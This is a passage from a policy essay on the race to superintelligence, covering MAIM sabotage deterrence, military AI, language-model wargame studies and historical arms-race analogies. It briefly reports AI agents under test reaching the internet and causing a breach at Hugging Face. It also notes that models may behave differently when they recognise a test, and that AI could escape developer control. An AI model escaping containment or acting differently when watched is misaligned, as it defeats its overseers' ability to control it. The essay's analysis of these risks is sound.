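OpenAI's later actions also count against the idea that it was racing regardless of the danger. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company says this significantly delayed its research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a small lead and a bitter rival could not risk such a pause. OpenAI may have been under less pressure than that team, or the incident may have convinced it that the danger was greater than it had thought.

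The published reports contain no evidence that staff kept the test running to meet a release date, or that managers had refused to extend the monitoring because it would slow research. The incident therefore does not show that racing causes accidents, though internal records could show whether racing played a part.

The harm came from an AI model that OpenAI was still studying, before any company had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumption that losing competitors can cause disasters is therefore more realistic than the assumption that only the winner can. A company could do damage before dropping out of the race, or without ever releasing its best model.

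The incident also shows why time matters, even if competition played no part in it. More than six weeks passed between the first sign that the agents were reaching the internet and the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI used that time poorly, but could have stopped the tests on any day. If development were twice as fast, a company might have only three weeks between noticing such a fault and testing a model that could do much more with it.

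## Could the race lead to war?

A race to superintelligence could lead to a deadly war before anyone builds it. A government that expected to lose the race might attack first. Two governments might each overestimate their own strength, because spies can't count AI systems the way they count missiles. If armed forces had handed decisions to machines, a small clash might escalate before any person could stop it.

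### Attacking a rival before it wins

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The attacker only needs to believe that fighting now is better than submitting later, even if it wants nothing that its rival has.

Suppose a government thinks a rival's AI project will produce a decisive strategic advantage with probability *p*, and that an attack would prevent this with probability *s*. If domination would cost the government *L*, and attacking would cost it *C* on average, including retaliation, an attack looks worthwhile when

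*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If *p* is 10 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, domination would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the expected harm from attacking. If *p* is 80 per cent instead, it would only have to be more than two and a half times as bad. The threshold therefore depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure.

The political scientist Karl Mueller makes a similar point in a collection published by the research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear state, a leader who believed that a rival was about to use it that way might still attack. Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that experts who convince governments that AI will transform the world may therefore make war more likely, though few people would want to keep governments ignorant.

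Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI project. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

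In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might tempt states to go to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

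The second finding is a problem for people who want America to race, because they tend to assume that winning would end the danger. A country that reached AGI first would have to decide whether to let its rival catch up a few months later. It would know from its own system what AGI could do, so it could no longer dismiss the threat as science fiction, and it might think its new strength protected it from retaliation. The first finding is only partly reassuring, because even a small chance of war between nuclear powers is a serious risk.

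### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China could slow American AI development by blockading the island, without attacking data centres in the United States. It would lose less by doing so because export controls already prevent it from buying many of the best chips. A blockade would still be enormously costly to China, because its factories also need Taiwan's ordinary chips.

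A crisis over Taiwan would be especially hard to interpret. Beijing wanted the island long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so Washington might not be able to tell whether a blockade was about sovereignty, chips or both. If Washington guessed wrong, it might offer a concession that China didn't care about, or prepare for a larger war than China intended.

### AI that nobody can count

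Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres, but they can't show what a data centre's computers are running. Tests of AI are also imprecise and often miss what a system can do. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power. A country might even enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its military networks.

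James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why such disagreements are dangerous. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 5 by fighting a war over it. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to get 45 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 45. If secret AI programmes lead each to think it has a 60 per cent chance, each expects 55. Their demands add up to 110, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

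In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't judge each other's abilities or intentions. She expects that period to be shorter if development is quick and rivals can watch it. AGI might then make crises safer, because a government could use it to simulate how an enemy would interpret a blockade, or whether sanctions would lead to fighting. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree about what would happen next.

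Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each is using. But racing gives everyone a reason to hide this information, and Kreps concedes that a state that is open while its rival is secretive could end up worse off. She says China might see an advantage in secrecy. AGI would not necessarily end the uncertainty either, because governments would immediately start wondering who was closest to superintelligence.

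Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up could still leave a decade or more to prepare. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks such rapid progress is itself destabilising. Governments could share test results and figures on computing power, which is the more convincing half of Kreps's proposal, without speeding up AI development.

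### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who bought the advertisement telling Trump to win "the AI War". In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build an AI that could dominate other powers. If everyone expected this, nobody would try to build such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

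For MAIM to work, a state must make clear in advance what it won't tolerate, detect a dangerous project, and be able to stop it without starting a wider war. Critics have found difficulties at every step.

**Detecting a project.** The largest AI projects need huge data centres and thousands of people, which spies can watch. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China will probably follow American progress closely, and American companies probably couldn't keep it out. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state might hide a project by building underground or spreading the work across many sites. Even a visible project may be hard to assess, because AI developers themselves often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

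Mistakes would be common even if intelligence agencies were good at identifying dangerous AI projects. Suppose that one large project in 20 is dangerous, and that an agency correctly classifies 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 90 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 as dangerous and wrongly flag 95. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and each false alarm might lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

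Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat. It could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but governments tend to resist blackmail.

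**Agreeing on a red line.** Hendrycks suggests that states should not tolerate thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He says this is the most likely route to superintelligence and would probably take months, which would leave time for sabotage. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that the process might move faster than Hendrycks expects. A developer could also approach the line gradually. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, 75 per cent the next and 90 per cent the year after, no single step would look like a reason for war, whereas in the Cold War everyone could recognise a nuclear attack.

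**Carrying out sabotage.** The three authors imagine attacks escalating from secretly spoiling a training run, through open cyberattacks, to bombing data centres. Abecassis doubts that the milder attacks would achieve much. Developers watch training closely and save copies of their models during it, so they could return to a copy made before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, China and the United States regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but didn't stop them.

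Physical attacks could do more damage, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised this and other objections in an earlier critique of MAIM. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that developers still need so much computing power in one place that states could cripple any project approaching superintelligence. The commenter also counts stealing a model as sabotage, because it removes the leader's advantage. Theft seems the most practical form of sabotage, but it leaves two countries with a dangerous AI instead of one.

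**Avoiding escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that sabotage was riskier than letting America go ahead. Sabotage that only delays a project may not frighten a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears being dominated. Abecassis concludes that states would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Such threats are more frightening but also much more likely to lead to general war.

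Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM could be worse than having no deterrent at all. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and since neither would know when the decisive moment had come, both would be tempted to act early. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

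Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer some of this criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They reject the idea that governments will fail to see what is at stake, and argue that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision, even its allies would have reason for alarm, since the state might lose control of those successors. This is a good reason to expect states to consider sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work or that both sides would know where to stop. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what rivals might do in a race than as a plan for keeping the peace.

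### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see both more easily than they can see a model's abilities. But states would also have to give up AI that might have been useful and safe.

Mazarr would give up the threats. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up with each other in AI, and make their societies harder to damage. They would also hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach and borrows from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

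Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM disagree mainly about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects thousands of small steps, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so that no country suddenly gains control over the rest. If he is right, neither side will ever have a strong reason to attack. If AI systems start improving themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and countries might abandon their promises of restraint after the first frightening intelligence report. Dispersed and hardened data centres would also be harder to shut down if the AI inside them escaped its developers' control.

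### Machines in a crisis

Two governments can also start a war that neither planned. In an exploratory study of conventional conflicts, RAND found that machines could escalate a crisis by accident, partly because they decide so quickly and partly because they don't interpret events as people do. For example, if one country's drone mistakes a ship's turn for an attack and fires, and the ship's automatic defences fire back, both governments may learn of the battle only after it has begun. A president who has two minutes to think, rather than an hour, probably can't ask whether the first shot was a mistake.

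The worst case would be an automated decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want a similar system.

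A promise about the launch decision also doesn't cover the steps leading up to it. An AI system might identify the incoming missiles, estimate the enemy's intentions and list the president's options. The president would still decide, but based on analysis that nobody had time to check. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials may trust such systems too much, and that an enemy could deceive or manipulate the systems.

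### Pressure to adopt military AI

Armed forces have some of the same reasons to hurry as AI companies. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and for contracts that let it put AI to any lawful use. It told its staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. That claim applies the third premise of the argument for building AI, that abstaining is more dangerous than going ahead, to weapons and military planning, and the Pentagon offered little evidence for it. A slow army may well lose a war to a fast one, but speed can be the main danger in a crisis that neither side wants to turn into a war.

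The demand for any lawful use led to a dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

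The government is right that an army can't safely depend on software that its supplier might change or withdraw during a war. But Anthropic was asking for limits on two uses, and a government that punishes a supplier for asking gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Companies' terms of service are a weak protection against automated war anyway, because the Pentagon can buy from a less cautious competitor. Firm limits would have to come from legislators, or from rival governments agreeing to the same limits.

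### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play the part of governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing among actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, even from the calm start, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

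In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the part of nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn a model could announce one action and take another, and accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

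Neither experiment included people playing the same game, so the results can't show whether models are more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with more than 100 national security experts. The experts played through a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, and the models then simulated the same discussions. The models often chose the same actions as the experts, but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its imaginary players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

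These games are poor predictors of a real war. The designers gave the models the option of using nuclear weapons, nobody dies if a model uses them, and models trained on novels and films may treat a crisis as a drama. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Payne's 21 games involved only three models, so the 95 per cent figure describes those models in that game and is weak evidence of what governments would do. No government is known to have let a language model decide whether to go to war.

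The experiments are more relevant to AI as an adviser, a role that armed forces are much more likely to give it. An official who asked GPT-5.2 how to handle a crisis might have received quite different advice depending on whether the question mentioned a deadline.

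## What happened when this argument was made about earlier weapons?

American leaders heard versions of this argument several times in the twentieth century, about weapons that Germany or the Soviet Union might build first. Historians can now compare what those leaders feared with what their rivals were doing, which nobody can yet do for China and superintelligence.

### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. They wrote that uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". The letter, reprinted in full in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, contains only two facts about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior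 official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. Neither fact showed that Germany was building a bomb, but the fear that it might was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier.

American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942, when the United States moved from research to building its own. That June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany (Wellerstein 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*). He assumed that people who knew the same physics would make the same decision. The Germans did know the physics, but at about that time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.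 Captured German physicists still thought they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945 (Bernstein and Cassidy 1995, *Bomb Apologetics*).

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb programme was making no real progress, because it had found no sign of the factories a bomb would have needed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), replied that he couldn't accept this as final while definite possibilities remained. In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that searched captured laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

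Groves had a point, since failing to find a German bomb project didn't prove that there wasn't one. If a German bomb would have been a thousand times worse than the cost of finishing the American one, and finishing it would have removed the danger, even a one in five hundred chance of a German bomb was enough to justify carrying on. But by this reasoning, almost no evidence could have justified stopping. Likewise, almost no evidence could persuade a government to abandon a race to superintelligence if it would do so only after ruling out every secret Chinese project.

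By 1944 the project also had other purposes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined it to deter Hitler, but that March he heard Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein writes that he was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others stayed. Many wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, some feared for their careers, and most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

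In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that fear of Germany had been their main motive for building the bomb. They now wanted to prevent another race, and predicted that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. If international control was hopeless, they added, America had even more reason to keep the bomb secret, because rivals would be more reluctant to join a race if they didn't know the weapon worked.

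A panel of senior scientists rejected a demonstration of the bomb because they thought it wouldn't make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Secrecy might have gained less time than the Chicago group hoped, because Soviet spies were already inside the project. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that the spies had supplied. America had raced against Germany, which was hardly competing, and its work helped the Soviet Union catch up. Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

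### The plan for international control

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an alternative to a nuclear arms race. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would run only safer facilities. Any national uranium plant would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. A government that seized one of the authority's plants would alarm other countries before it could make many bombs.

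Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until it could see that the controls worked. The Soviet Union would not accept controls while only America had the bomb, and wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. By the end of the year the plan was effectively dead.

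A different order of steps might not have saved it. Franck and colleagues had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, stood in the way of agreement. Matthew Rendall, lead author of the 2026 paper on the three dangers of an AI race, thinks the desire was missing too. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

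### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 shocked officials in Washington, although most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. Some officials and physicists, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. This bomb would use a fission explosion to set off fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. Its supporters said that the Soviets were bound to build one, and that without one America would at best become a second-class power.

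The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though it gave the effort a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report, it recommended making more atomic bombs for the battlefield.

Six of the eight members who attended wanted an unconditional promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack just as well. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to link American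 restraint to a pledge by other countries. They thought the world could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

Truman ordered a major programme to build the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. By later accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he decided there was no choice. He had tried to keep the question secret, and according to The New York Review of Books, he pressed for an early decision after journalists began to write about it. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a much smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

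Soviet work would probably not have stopped if Truman had decided otherwise. Both countries had studied the idea for years and started high-priority programmes at about the same time. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later dismissed the possibility that Stalin would have agreed to give it up. But Soviet leaders had also overestimated the American effort. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, they took reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof that it was intensive, and responded by adding a second team of theorists, which Sakharov joined. At that point, the Americans had never given the work high priority.

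Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked how much danger America would have faced if it had held back on the hydrogen bomb and the Soviets had not. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compares what happened with two alternatives. In both, the Soviet test of August 1953 prompts the Americans to start a crash programme.

| Course of events | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
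|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst alternative, the Soviets would have led by only a few months. York thinks this would have made little difference, because it takes several years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons, and America could build them faster. America would also have had an ordinary half-megaton atomic bomb, which it tested in 1952 and which was more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

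York expected a Soviet delay because Mike had shown the Soviets that a much better design existed. A 1990 investigation, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reissued, suggests that Mike's fallout could also have revealed the essential secret of the design, as Soviet fallout did for the British in 1955. But Sakharov recalled that when he and a colleague collected snow to look for traces of Mike, a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain. The Soviets may have learned little from Mike except that a very large bomb was possible.

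York's alternatives are guesses, and he wrote them knowing that no war had followed, but they still seriously weaken Truman's reasoning. The Russians could and did build the bomb, but that didn't mean America had to build it first. Restraint would probably have been safe because America already had a weapon that could deter the new one. York thought it much less likely than not that Truman's and Stalin's successors would have been able to turn that restraint into an agreement.

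### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies, which knew little about Soviet factories, estimated what the Soviets could build if they tried hard. Some of their forecasts allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

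The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, new satellite photographs led the US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now think that about four were ready for use. The Soviets had decided not to build many of their clumsy first missiles. As Compton had done in his forecast about Germany, the Americans had assumed that a rival would do what it was capable of doing.

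Several groups and leaders had reasons to encourage the error or leave it uncorrected. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, made some of the highest estimates. Kennedy's party could use the error to accuse the Republicans of neglecting defence. Photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Dwight Eisenhower grounds for doubt, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union and he didn't want to reveal the flights. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reinforced the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Hostile states sometimes exaggerate their strength, so a rival's announcements aren't reliable evidence of a race, even when they appear to admit to one.

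Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The new government sped up its missile programmes anyway, and in October it announced how far ahead America was. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the American lead, and brought the two countries close to nuclear war. By 1967 America had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Soviets built intercontinental missiles quickly after the Cuban crisis and overtook the American total around the end of the decade, so the large Soviet force that Americans had feared in 1960 appeared only after America had built its own. Kennedy's build-up was not the only cause, since Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba and his successors had ambitions of their own.

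### Biological weapons

Biological weapons provide the strongest historical evidence against trusting a rival's restraint. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and destroy its stocks. The country had a working arsenal, and tests over the Pacific had shown that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to nuclear ones. They also feared that perfecting them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale.

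The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention in 1972 that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards, the Soviet government set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, called Biopreparat, to develop the weapons in secret. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

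The Soviets expanded their program after America stopped its own. Some of them believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. They may have believed this sincerely, or because it was convenient for weapons scientists to believe. Either way, America made a real sacrifice and still did not convince the people it most needed to convince.

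It is much harder to show that giving up biological weapons left the United States worse off. The Soviet programme was a real danger, especially as America ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972. But an American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from smallpox, whereas vaccines would have, and the convention allowed work on them. Nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and because the Soviet programme was secret, Moscow could not use it to frighten anyone into concessions. An American programme would also have risked leaks like the one at Sverdlovsk and taught more people how to make plagues.

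Critics of Nixon's decision can fairly reply that scientists still designing biological weapons might have recognised the Soviet work sooner. But America could have spent more on intelligence and vaccines without making any weapons. Its worst mistake was to relax after signing a treaty it couldn't verify.

This precedent may not hold for superintelligence. Nixon could risk Soviet cheating because germ weapons would not have let the Soviets disarm the United States. If a secret Chinese superintelligence could do that, the United States might have no chance to recover from its decision to hold back. The Soviet deception is therefore a strong argument against relying on promises about AI, but a weaker one for matching whatever a rival builds.

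### Why dangerous weapons stay

A country that builds a weapon in an emergency seldom gives it up when the emergency ends. Rendall explains why in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of the atomic bomb. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. By the time most recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control only while its effects are still hard to foresee.

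Nuclear weapons also seem to make big wars rarer but far worse. Suppose deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. A president serving eight years faces a risk of about 8 per cent, and may think it worth taking to prevent ordinary wars. Over a century, the risk is about 63 per cent. Each government can take the same risk and leave most of the danger to its successors, though whether it has any right to do so is a separate moral question.

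Agreements to limit the danger can also end while the weapons remain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. This left the two countries without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer, 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*).

Rendall thinks AI could become locked in the same way. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: companies climb a ladder in the dark and earn more money at every rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which one that is. One more rung may always look worth the risk. Rendall also doubts that an aligned superintelligence would necessarily stay aligned, though many people assume that aligning one would end the danger.

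Nixon's decision shows that lock-in isn't inevitable, although he gave up weapons his generals hardly relied on. Governments and businesses would find it much harder to give up a superintelligence that already ran their factories and armies. A country can race now and be careful later only if it can stop later, and the record of nuclear weapons is discouraging.

### Do arms races cause wars?

Four American decisions are too few to show how often arms races end in war, but political scientists have studied larger sets of cases. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) became wars, compared with three (4 per cent) of the other 71. His finding started a long debate.

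Much of Wallace's result came from the way he counted. He treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so a war between two countries on one side and three on the other could count six times. The two world wars, which both followed arms races, therefore had a very large effect. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such cases and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that more than three-quarters of the wars had followed no mutual build-up.

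*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) supports its claim that arms races can cause wars with a 2005 study by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison. They compared rival states that were in arms races with rival states that were not, instead of starting from disputes, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is better evidence because it is fairer to compare rivals with other rivals.

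The link between arms races and war doesn't prove that the weapons caused the wars. If two governments expect to fight next year, both will buy weapons this year, and the arms race will come before the war without having caused it. Researchers can identify which states were rivals, but they can't measure how much each government feared an attack. Some build-ups may also have prevented wars by persuading an aggressor that it would lose. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary armies and navies, and the longest nuclear arms race ended without a war between the superpowers. An arms race is therefore a reasonable warning sign of war, but researchers can't use these studies to estimate how likely a race to superintelligence would be to cause one.

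### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Truman could decide whether America built the hydrogen bomb because his government controlled the laboratories and the plutonium. Private companies build frontier AI, and they would have commercial reasons to race against one another even if the United States and China were on good terms. A president who decided to stop them would also need laws to do it.

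The companies' customers would also lose some useful services. Oppenheimer's committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen civilian uses, so giving it up would not have deprived anyone of a medicine or a job. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would likewise be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. That may be true of a secret military project. But today the same companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train their most capable models, so it will be hard to give up the dangerous work without also giving up some of those services.

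AI is also far easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Soviet spies supplied the design of an atomic bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a thief with a model's weights needs only chips. York argued that a country could hold back, see a rival's test and still catch up in time. That is less reassuring for AI, because the rival might have thousands of working copies within hours of a successful test, although theft could end its lead just as quickly.

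Finally, an AI system might escape control. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, but they calculated that it wouldn't. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Germs are the closest precedent, because they can spread without anyone ordering it, as anthrax did in Sverdlovsk. But anthrax doesn't plan, and doctors could treat some of its victims. If York was right that America didn't need to build the hydrogen bomb, building it wasted money and gave the Soviets useful hints, but the bombs stayed under the Air Force's control.

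## Is the world safer if the most careful developer leads?

Supporters of building advanced AI can argue that even if the technology is dangerous, the world may be better off if careful people build it first. Truman couldn't make this argument for the hydrogen bomb, which was about equally destructive whoever built it. An AI system may be much safer from one developer than from another, because its behaviour depends on how the developer trains it, tests it and guards it against misuse.

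### If someone else would build it anyway

The argument relies on replaceability, the idea that an action makes no difference if somebody else would otherwise do the same thing at the same time. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but if an equally good scientist would otherwise take the job, refusing it seems to save nobody.

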